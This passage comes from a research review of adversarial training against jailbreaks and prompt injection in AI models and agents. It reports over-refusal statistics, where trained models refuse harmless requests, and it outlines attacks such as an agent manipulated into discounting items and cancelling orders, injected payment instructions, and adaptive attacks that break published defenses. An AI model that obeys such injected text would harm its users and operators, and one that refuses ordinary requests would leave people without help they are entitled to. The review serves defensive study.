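In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran more of these checks on a small agent, Qwen3.5-9B. Their method trains each side against saved versions of its opponent as well as the current one, which should make old tricks harder to forget. They tested the agent on 1,187 tasks against an attacker that could place several injections in each run and adapt the later ones. Averaged over three runs of each task, the attack success rate was 41.3% before training, 28.1% after self-play without saved opponents and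 25.8% after self-play with them.

A defender can evidently improve throughout self-play and still fail a quarter of the time. The researchers then had two stronger models do similar tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack them. Fine-tuning the agent on the runs in which the stronger model completed the task safely cut the attack success rate to 0.2%.

In the first of two harder tests, four saved attackers made two attempts each, and at least one succeeded on 5.0% of tasks. In the second, an attacker continued training against the frozen final agent, and its success rate never exceeded 0.6%.

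In a comparison with equal amounts of fine-tuning data, self-play helped in two ways:

| Agent before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on responses to fixed attacks | Fine-tuned on responses to the saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained by self-play | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The percentages are attack success rates with one run per task. Self-play gave the agent a better starting point and produced attackers that led to better fine-tuning data.

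However, the attackers in these tests were trained from the same base model as the agent. A separate benchmark, AgentLAB, used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the attacker. Its success rate was 37.4% against the original agent, 15.8% after self-play and 14.1% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, the final stage, had almost eliminated the earlier attackers' success but barely reduced GPT-5.4's, although the tasks were also different.

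### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is a strong attacker outside its training scenarios. When OpenAI announced the model in July 2026, it reported a rerun of the 2025 prompt-injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers broke 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

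GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. Once its training was finished, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company sorted some of these attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and every agentic coding task. The main results for GPT-5.6 were:

| Test | Result |
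|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the held-out competition scenarios | Under 4% average success across attempts |
| The strongest saved attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them, after correcting one grading error |

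The announcement adds that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

These are large improvements, especially on fake chains of thought. But on the hardest held-out sets, between 11% and almost half of the attacks still counted as successes. Some of these are grading errors or ambiguous cases, which keep any model from a perfect score. The under-4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying would succeed more often.

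The comparisons between models also can't show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The smaller experiment with frozen and learning attackers is better evidence for the method, because it compares defenders trained against different attackers.

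### Where the tests are weakest

The most serious limitation is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks. Holding out scenarios and the strongest attacks shows that GPT-5.6 didn't just memorize examples, but the test attacks may still follow the same patterns as the training attacks. An attacker that uses different methods could find failures that GPT-Red misses, as GPT-5.4 may have done with the smaller agent. The human-written attacks avoid this problem, but their writers targeted older models and couldn't revise the attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

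Attackers also learned to exploit ambiguous grading. In one example, the instructions forbade emojis and Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker won even though the defender's reply was reasonable. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common tricks. They inflate the attack success rate, and training on them could teach a defender to refuse legitimate requests. One of OpenAI's benchmarks consists of attacks from a run that specialized in these tricks, so a better score on it may partly reflect a better guess at how the grader will score a reply.

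GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The results for GPT-5.6 are therefore limited evidence of how well it resists these attacks. Attacks over several messages also remained a problem for Self-RedTeam, which trains on single messages. On Qwen2.5-14B, its training cut the success rate of PAIR from 21.8% to 10.8%, but that of X-Teaming, which plans an attack across a whole conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

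## What does worst-case training cost in helpfulness, ability and compute?

Worst-case training can make a model refuse harmless requests, weaken it on ordinary tasks and multiply the computation needed for training. In chat models trained against jailbreaks, the largest loss is usually from over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Their scores on knowledge tests barely change. Agents trained against prompt injections can fail more than half of the tasks they used to complete, although better training methods prevent most of these failures.

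### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks of different sizes. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of unaltered test images correctly. Training against pixel changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 lowered this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. Under attacks of size 8, the network trained against changes of up to 8 classified 41.9% of images correctly, while the ordinary network got none right. Repeating the size-8 training with unaltered images as half of each batch raised accuracy on unaltered images to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%.

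They also constructed a two-class dataset in which the trade-off is provable. As in Balcan and colleagues' simulation, the attacker can reverse many weak features but not the one strong feature. The strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average indicates the right class more than 99% of the time.

If p is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

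accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 19%. Counting through 10,000 examples shows why:

1. Without an attack, the strong feature is wrong in 500 examples, where it disagrees with the weak features.
2. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make only 100 mistakes. It can therefore side with the strong feature in at most 100 of the 500 disagreements, or 20%.
3. The attacker now reverses the weak features in every example. The strong feature is still right in 9,500, but the weak ones contradict it. These examples look just like the disagreements in step 1, so the classifier again sides with the strong feature at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right.
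4. In the other 500, every feature points to the wrong class. The classifier could get these right only by going against all its evidence, which would use up its allowance of mistakes on ordinary examples. The limit is therefore 1,900 out of 10,000.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Choosing it lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points but raises accuracy under attack from at most 19% to 95%, a trade-off many developers would accept. The trade-off here comes from how the two classes overlap, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

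Real photographs may not overlap in this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two such training photographs differ by at least 54 in some pixel value, while the usual attacker can change each value by only 8. The paper also proves that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier gets every example right even after any change smaller than r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image, and such a change can't bring the image closer to another class than to its own. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27.

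The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier, which would require knowing where every possible image of each class lies. But it suggests that current training methods are partly responsible for the lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them and improved test accuracy with and without attacks. The gains Rice and colleagues got from extra images support the same conclusion. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfect classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but note that networks may still depend on fragile features to reach their usual accuracy.

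For photographs, then, the trade-off probably isn't inevitable. Language is harder, because a biology student and an attacker can ask the same question in the same words, and no classifier can tell identical requests apart. OpenAI argued in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5, an earlier model, that all-or-nothing refusals are especially unsuited to topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The company moved towards "safe completions", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. This makes the overlap between harmless and harmful requests less of a problem, because the model no longer has to choose between full help and none.

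### How much more do chat models refuse?

Hu and colleagues measured knowledge and over-refusal separately. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B in percent, next to the share of harmful requests that at least one attack broke, with the attempt limits given earlier:

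| Training | MMLU | XSTest prompts answered | Broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 66.0 | 100 |
| CAT | 63.7 | 46.4 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9 | 44.4 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 61.2 | 45.6 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 64.4 | 53.6 | 88 |
| DAT | 63.9 | 46.4 | 36 |

CAT left the MMLU score almost unchanged but cut XSTest compliance by about 20 points. The study doesn't specify which XSTest prompts were scored, but every score is a multiple of 1/250 and XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the drop very likely reflects over-refusal.

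More robust models don't always refuse more prompts. DAT was much more robust than CAT but answered the same share of XSTest prompts. Training on 16 diffusion prompts per harmful answer instead of one also made the model more robust, while compliance stayed at around 40%. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, DAT lowered XSTest compliance from 74.8% to 46.4%, while CAT lowered it to 54.4%. DAT also lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 86.2% to 81.6%.

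Both CAT and DAT included a penalty for drifting from the original model in this study. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two models' probabilities for each next word in ordinary conversations. Suppose the original model begins an answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, the penalty is 0.04, but at 50% each it is 0.37. The penalty therefore barely restricts small changes but strongly discourages a large shift towards refusing ordinary requests.

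The 20-point drop happened despite this penalty. One likely reason is that ordinary conversations contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the penalty has little effect on how the model handles them. Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty and the number of attack steps. At settings that kept compliance close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust to diffusion prompts as earlier methods, which stopped the attack on only 6–23% of requests. At its main settings, DAT stopped it on 68%.

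Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN, their reweighting method, on 40 simple harmless queries. The results below include the best and worst cases. T controls how much extra weight hard examples get, and the attack success rate is an average over four kinds of attack.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT with WARDEN, T learned gradually | 0% | 65% |
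| Llama3-8B, CAT with WARDEN, T recalculated per batch | 4.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN, T recalculated per batch | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT with WARDEN, T learned gradually | 0% | 100% |

No attacks succeeded against two of these models, but one of them failed 14 of the 40 harmless queries and the other answered them all. Attack success rate therefore doesn't measure usefulness, and a model that refused everything would also score zero. Averaging can also hide a loss of helpfulness. The Llama3-8B model that answered 65% of harmless queries had an average utility score of 74.8%, down from 83.6% with plain CAT. Three of the four scores in that average came from knowledge and reasoning tests and hardly changed.

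### Why refusing doesn't solve prompt injection

A refusal stops a jailbreak completely and leaves no legitimate task unfinished, because the user's request is itself harmful. He and colleagues point out that in a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attack arrives with information the agent needs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that came by email, and the email also contains an injected instruction to send $10 to another account. If the agent refuses, the $10 is safe but the invoice goes unpaid, and anyone who can email the user could stop the agent from working. The agent has to use the invoice details and ignore the injected instruction.

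Measuring a defense's effect on helpfulness takes two measures besides the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes despite an injection. Results for PromptGuard, a filter that discards suspicious material before the agent reads it, show why both matter. On Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard cut the success rate of ChatInject, an attack that makes one attempt per task, from 46.2% to 0.2%. Benign utility was 63.9%, slightly above the undefended agent's 61.9%. But under attack, the filtered agent completed only 16.2% of the user's tasks, compared with 31.9% for the undefended agent, because the filter had discarded information the agent needed.

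Adversarial training can also reduce benign utility. The earlier comparison of attack tools covered only robustness. The same agents' benign utility was:

| Agent and training method | Before training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.86% | 54.64% | 60.82% | 59.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 61.86% | 49.48% | 53.61% | 58.76% |
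| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.21% | 29.90% | 25.77% | 35.05% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 40.21% | 15.46% | 16.49% | 29.90% |

Fine-tuning on attacks from the two older tools cut Llama-8B's benign utility to between 15% and 30%. In the worst case, the agent went from completing 39 of the test's 97 tasks to completing 15. Some of that agent's apparent robustness may just be a loss of ability, since an agent that rarely finishes anything is also less likely to finish an attacker's task. Fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks gave Llama-8B good robustness, with a worst result of 5.0%, but the agent completed 10 fewer ordinary tasks than before.

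The complete PIPETTE method, which also changes the defender's training, avoided the loss. Benign utility rose from 61.86% to 64.95% on Qwen3-4B and from 40.21% to 41.24% on Llama-8B. These gains were only three tasks and one task, respectively, so they are better evidence that training did no measurable harm than that it made the agents more capable.

### Feedback on individual words

He and colleagues suggest why the simpler methods lose so much. In fine-tuning, the agent copies recorded actions but gets no feedback when its own actions differ from them, so it may learn to stop whenever a document contains something that sounds like an instruction. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own actions, but only as one score for the whole run, so an agent that ignores the injection but stops too early gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker money.

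PIPETTE adds feedback on each token. After the agent has acted, the trainer computes how probable each token would have been under two different notes. One note tells the agent to ignore the injection, and the other tells it to obey. The feedback is based on

log(probability with the "ignore" note / probability with the "obey" note)

If a token has a probability of 60% with the first note and 20% with the second, its value is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the value is −1.1. The trainer subtracts the batch average and limits extreme values. An agent that resisted the injection but didn't finish the task can then get credit for the useful parts of its work.

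They tested the parts of this training on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | ChatInject success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| One score per run | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With reasoning checks added | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With token feedback also added | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The reasoning checks, in which the agent looks for injected instructions before acting, produced most of the later gain in utility under attack. Token feedback mainly improved benign utility, but only by four tasks out of 97, so its benefit is less certain.

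The results were similar for larger models when they were not under attack. Qwen3.6-27B completed 90 of the 97 tasks after PIPETTE training and 91 before. A rival defence reduced the number to 82. However, in the adaptive tests, with up to about 250 attack attempts on each of 40 tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's utility under attack fell from 97.5% to 87.5% with one search method and to 90.0% with the other.

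### What the search costs

Most of the extra computation goes into the inner step, the search for attacks. Hu and colleagues used 20 attack steps per harmful example for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. Each attack step takes one gradient computation and the model update takes another, so an attacked example needs about 21 or 41 gradient computations instead of one. Half of the training data needs no search, which roughly halves the average. DAT also requires generating and testing 100,000 diffusion prompts in advance.

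This training needs only modest compute for small models. Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which covered four models and many versions of the training, took at least 1,162 GPU hours in total, or about 48 days on a single GPU. WARDEN's reweighting adds very little compute because it only requires finding one number per batch.

Searching for attacks on agents takes more compute, because each attempt runs the agent through a task. Applying the 250-attempt test search to all 560 training tasks could take 140,000 runs. Training an attacker model spreads the compute over many tasks. RL-Hammer tried 128 attacks in each of 250 steps, or 32,000 in total. That is roughly 7 attempts per saved attack for Qwen3-4B and 19 for Llama-8B, which was harder to break.

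After training, a defended model can run with little extra compute or time. PIPETTE changed Qwen3-4B's token use by −28% to +16%, depending on the type of task, and added at most 0.62 seconds per task. A defence that runs the agent a second time to check for injections took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as PIPETTE.

At the other extreme, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's training was on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. Few other developers could afford that, but OpenAI can spread the cost because it can use the finished attacker both to train new models and to test them.

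### Did GPT-5.6 keep its abilities?

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more or doing less. The company reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities "remain unaffected", based on general capability tests and on over-refusal tasks it designed itself. This is plausible because training rewarded defenders for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack.

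But the announcement's text gives no scores for either kind of test, so readers can't tell how large a loss the tests could have detected. Over-refusal results also depend heavily on which prompts the developer chooses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Llama3-8B still answered all 40 simple queries after plain CAT, while Hu and colleagues found a 20-point drop for the same method and model on XSTest's harder prompts.

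OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack results can't show that a model is still helpful unless they are reported with the share of harmless requests it refuses. To isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained the same way but without them. If it used an older model instead, general improvements between releases could hide a loss in helpfulness or ability.

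## Does the robustness hold against attackers who adapt?

Adversarial training usually makes a model harder to break, but adaptive attackers, who design or revise their attacks to beat the particular defense in use, still find ways to break it. Doing so takes anywhere from seconds of computing on small open models to several hours of an expert's time on the best-protected commercial systems.

A robust model can still fail if an attacker makes more attempts than the developer allowed for, or uses a kind of attack that training didn't include. It may also resist every attack at release but fail months later, once people have studied it and shared what they found.

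### Why a fixed test set overstates durability

Developers often test a defense on a saved collection of attacks. They usually try each attack once, and the collection doesn't include attacks invented after it was made. A model can learn to resist every attack in the collection and still fail against a new one.

Saved attacks also work less often when they are rerun, even on a model that has had no more training. An attack enters the collection because it worked once, perhaps by luck. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on the models they had worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but many didn't. If 60% of a collection works the second time, an unchanged model will seem to have improved by 40 percentage points.

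### Redwood's injury classifier

An early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured robustness by how long people took to find a failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had a language model write the next sentence of a story. A classifier then had to reject any sentence that injured a character. They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly harmless, and then attacked it in three rounds:

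1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted. After human labelling, this added 12,514 examples, about a fifth of them injurious.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples.

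After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. For the final comparison they removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time, so any difference came from the kind of data and not the amount. The average time that contractors needed to find one failure roughly doubled:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
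| Using the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

An attacker could recover most of that loss by using better tools. Someone who needed 20 minutes to find each failure in the original classifier by hand could use the tool to find one in the final classifier in 26 minutes.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the difference between the original and final classifiers. Of 100,033 fresh excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed only two of those, so on this sample adversarial training seemed to have achieved nothing.

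The remaining failures seem to come from weaknesses that were there from the start and that three rounds of training hadn't fixed, since attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The contractors also tended to find borderline cases, while the researchers, using different rules of thumb, found more blatant injuries when they attacked the classifier themselves. And the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, so it often missed injuries that a passage only implied. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do much better but still have the same basic problem.

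The defender's effort is hard to compare with the attacker's. At 13 minutes each, the 4,904 rewrites alone would take the defender more than 1,000 hours, while the time an attacker needs to find each failure rose by 13 minutes. The defender does this work only once, so it can still be worthwhile against many attackers who each need many failures, but it is a poor trade if a single failure is a catastrophe.

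### Twelve defenses, attacked again

Three years later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defenses for language models (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

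The automated attackers all worked in a loop, proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping what worked best and revising it. In the search version, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. The reinforcement-learning version updated the attacking model's parameters based on what succeeded. A gradient-based version was less reliable. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in an online competition. The researchers set no tight limit on attempts or computation because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense at all. They checked the successes by hand.

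Three of the twelve defenses relied on training against attacks. Meta-SecAlign, which performed worse than SecPO in the earlier comparison, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's saved attacks, but the search attacker raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which also trains models to resist prompt injection. The same kind of attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench's harmful requests against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks.

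Nasr and colleagues think these defenses failed because they trained on attacks prepared in advance. In their reading of the research on images, only methods that search for new attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack they search for. SecPO fits this explanation, since it searched for attacks on the latest version of the model during training and held up far better than Meta-SecAlign under adaptive attack.

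Even so, training on a worst-case objective doesn't guarantee robustness against attackers who adapt. Data Sentinel, one of the other nine defenses, is a detector trained with a min-max objective to catch adaptive prompt injections. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time. The attack redefined the terms of the user's task instead of telling the model to drop it, and the inner search had probably never produced an attack like that.

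Knowing how a defense works helps the attacker too. The search attacks beat MELON, the defense that runs an agent a second time to check for injections, 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the attack success rate by about 19 percentage points, but only until someone worked out the design.

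Automated attacks can also miss failures that people find. On a subset of the defenses and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with many people, so it is weak evidence of skill per attempt. But a developer can't conclude from a failed automated attack that a determined group of people would also fail.

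### Gemini before and after adversarial training

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) directly compares fixed and adaptive tests on a commercial model. The researchers wrote varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to produce many thousands of successful injections. They paired these with responses that ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the resulting data. They also used reinforcement learning.

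The fixed test had 1,799 prompts, with injections that the researchers had built against the older Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They then let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5. The goal was to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker, through either an email or a calendar event. Each attack built several injections, using anywhere from about 500 to 125,000 queries to the model. The table gives the share of new conversations in which the best of those injections worked, with one try per conversation:

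| Attack | Route | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rows fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points (the paper calls it a 47% reduction). The improvement is real but much smaller than the earlier drop from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

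The style of attack seems to matter more than whether the training data included the tool. Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, nearly stopped working. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, and both remained dangerous. TAP's 94.6% success rate came on the calendar, which was not in the training data, but the unfamiliar tool probably doesn't explain it. The other two attacks' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email, which was in the training data. TAP also didn't need a longer search. It found its best injection after 2,160 queries with either tool, fewer than it had used against Gemini 2.0.

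Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in much more than adversarial training, so the table can't isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made the natural-language attacks more effective. If so, adversarial training may have helped more than the totals indicate.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. The researchers had earlier applied eight other defenses to Gemini 2.0 and tried three attacks against each. The adapted attack did worse than the original in eight of the 24 combinations, possibly because the defense gave the attack's search misleading feedback. A careful test therefore includes both the original and adapted attacks.

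### What happens when hundreds of people try

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that provides the best public record of sustained human attacks on agents. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through indirect prompt injection. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers.

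Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A few models began to fail faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a strategy worth repeating. One of these was SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

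The failures were spread unevenly across scenarios, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios (80%), but they broke 13. Attempts weren't spread evenly, which explains some of the gap, but the model probably also resisted attacks far better in some scenarios than in others.

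New attacks also transfer between models. With small changes of wording, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Training a strong model on attacks collected from weak ones may therefore teach it very little.

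The security company Gray Swan has continued to run the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Repeated rounds keep the attacks current, but the models and scenarios change between rounds, so a falling success rate wouldn't show whether any particular model had remained robust over time.

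In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that laboratories have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. In the first contest, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacks on agents now take much more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. It is good news that models are harder to attack, but this also means that an unbroken model may have faced fewer capable testers.

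### Newer models and repeated attempts

Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts, which is more informative than a single percentage. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

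As in the competition, some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, since at least one of 200 independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would almost always succeed. The two later figures equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards protected three of them. The contrast with coding is more striking, because it shows that the same model can look secure or badly exposed depending on the setting.

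Outside testers also record how long a jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a system's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its team has found one in every system it tested. But for requests about biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says it rose from roughly 10 minutes to 7 hours.

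Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort rather than smarter models, since scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. Neither result shows how much of the engineering was adversarial training, and AISI's figures describe a system's safeguards as a whole.

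Automation can also reduce the expert time an attack requires. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defense that takes a specialist seven hours to break offers less protection once a program can do the specialist's work.

A model may resist every attack in an existing test only because the test is old. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red says that its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, and Wallace and colleagues had to use their own attacker to find GPT-5.6's remaining failures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in simulated office work, and the company says no other known benchmark has broken Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an interest in finding danger.

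There is much less evidence about what happens to a single model after release. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Outsiders can't check a review of private conversations, so the case leaves mostly open whether a model's robustness lasts.

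### How much computation does an attack take?

Counting an attacker's attempts treats a quick template and a long gradient search as equal. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations the attacker's computers perform. It plots the attack's success rate on harmful requests against the average computation per request, then uses each curve to find the computation at which the success rate reaches 50%.

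They tested ten small open models with three attacks and up to ten attempts per request. One attack wrapped the request in ready-made templates, and the other two were PAIR and GCG. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL makes the most relevant case, because its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. The table gives success rates within ten attempts on HarmBench:

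| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

Training made the model more robust to PAIR, which writes the kind of prompt the model had seen. It hardly changed the model's robustness to the templates, and it made the model much easier to break with GCG, whose suffixes look nothing like natural language.

Protection also varied by subject. The template attack took about five times as much computation to break half of the harassment requests as to break half of the cybercrime requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the safety data probably covered some subjects much better than others.

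Later training can also weaken robustness. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, when the templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts. That figure rose to 90% after two more stages, training on preference data and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. PAIR's success rate rose from 42% to 79% over the same stages. A laboratory would need to repeat its robustness tests each time it retrains a model.

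Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one about 15 times larger raised the computation that GCG needed by a factor of 20, but raised it by only 2.8 for the templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests on the larger model. Most of GCG's increase comes from its many trial runs, each of which needs roughly 15 times the computation on the larger model, rather than from better resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues connect these results with an earlier finding by Howe and colleagues that attacks improve predictably with more computation, while size alone doesn't consistently make a model more robust.

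All of these attacks required little computation. A full run of PAIR or the templates over 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one GPU, or 9 to 18 seconds per request, while GCG took one to three minutes per request. SafeRL raised the computation PAIR needed to break half of the requests by about 43%, which an attacker would barely notice. None of the attacks adapted to the defense, so an attacker who does adapt may need even less computation. The models tested were small, and the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

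### Is a higher cost enough?

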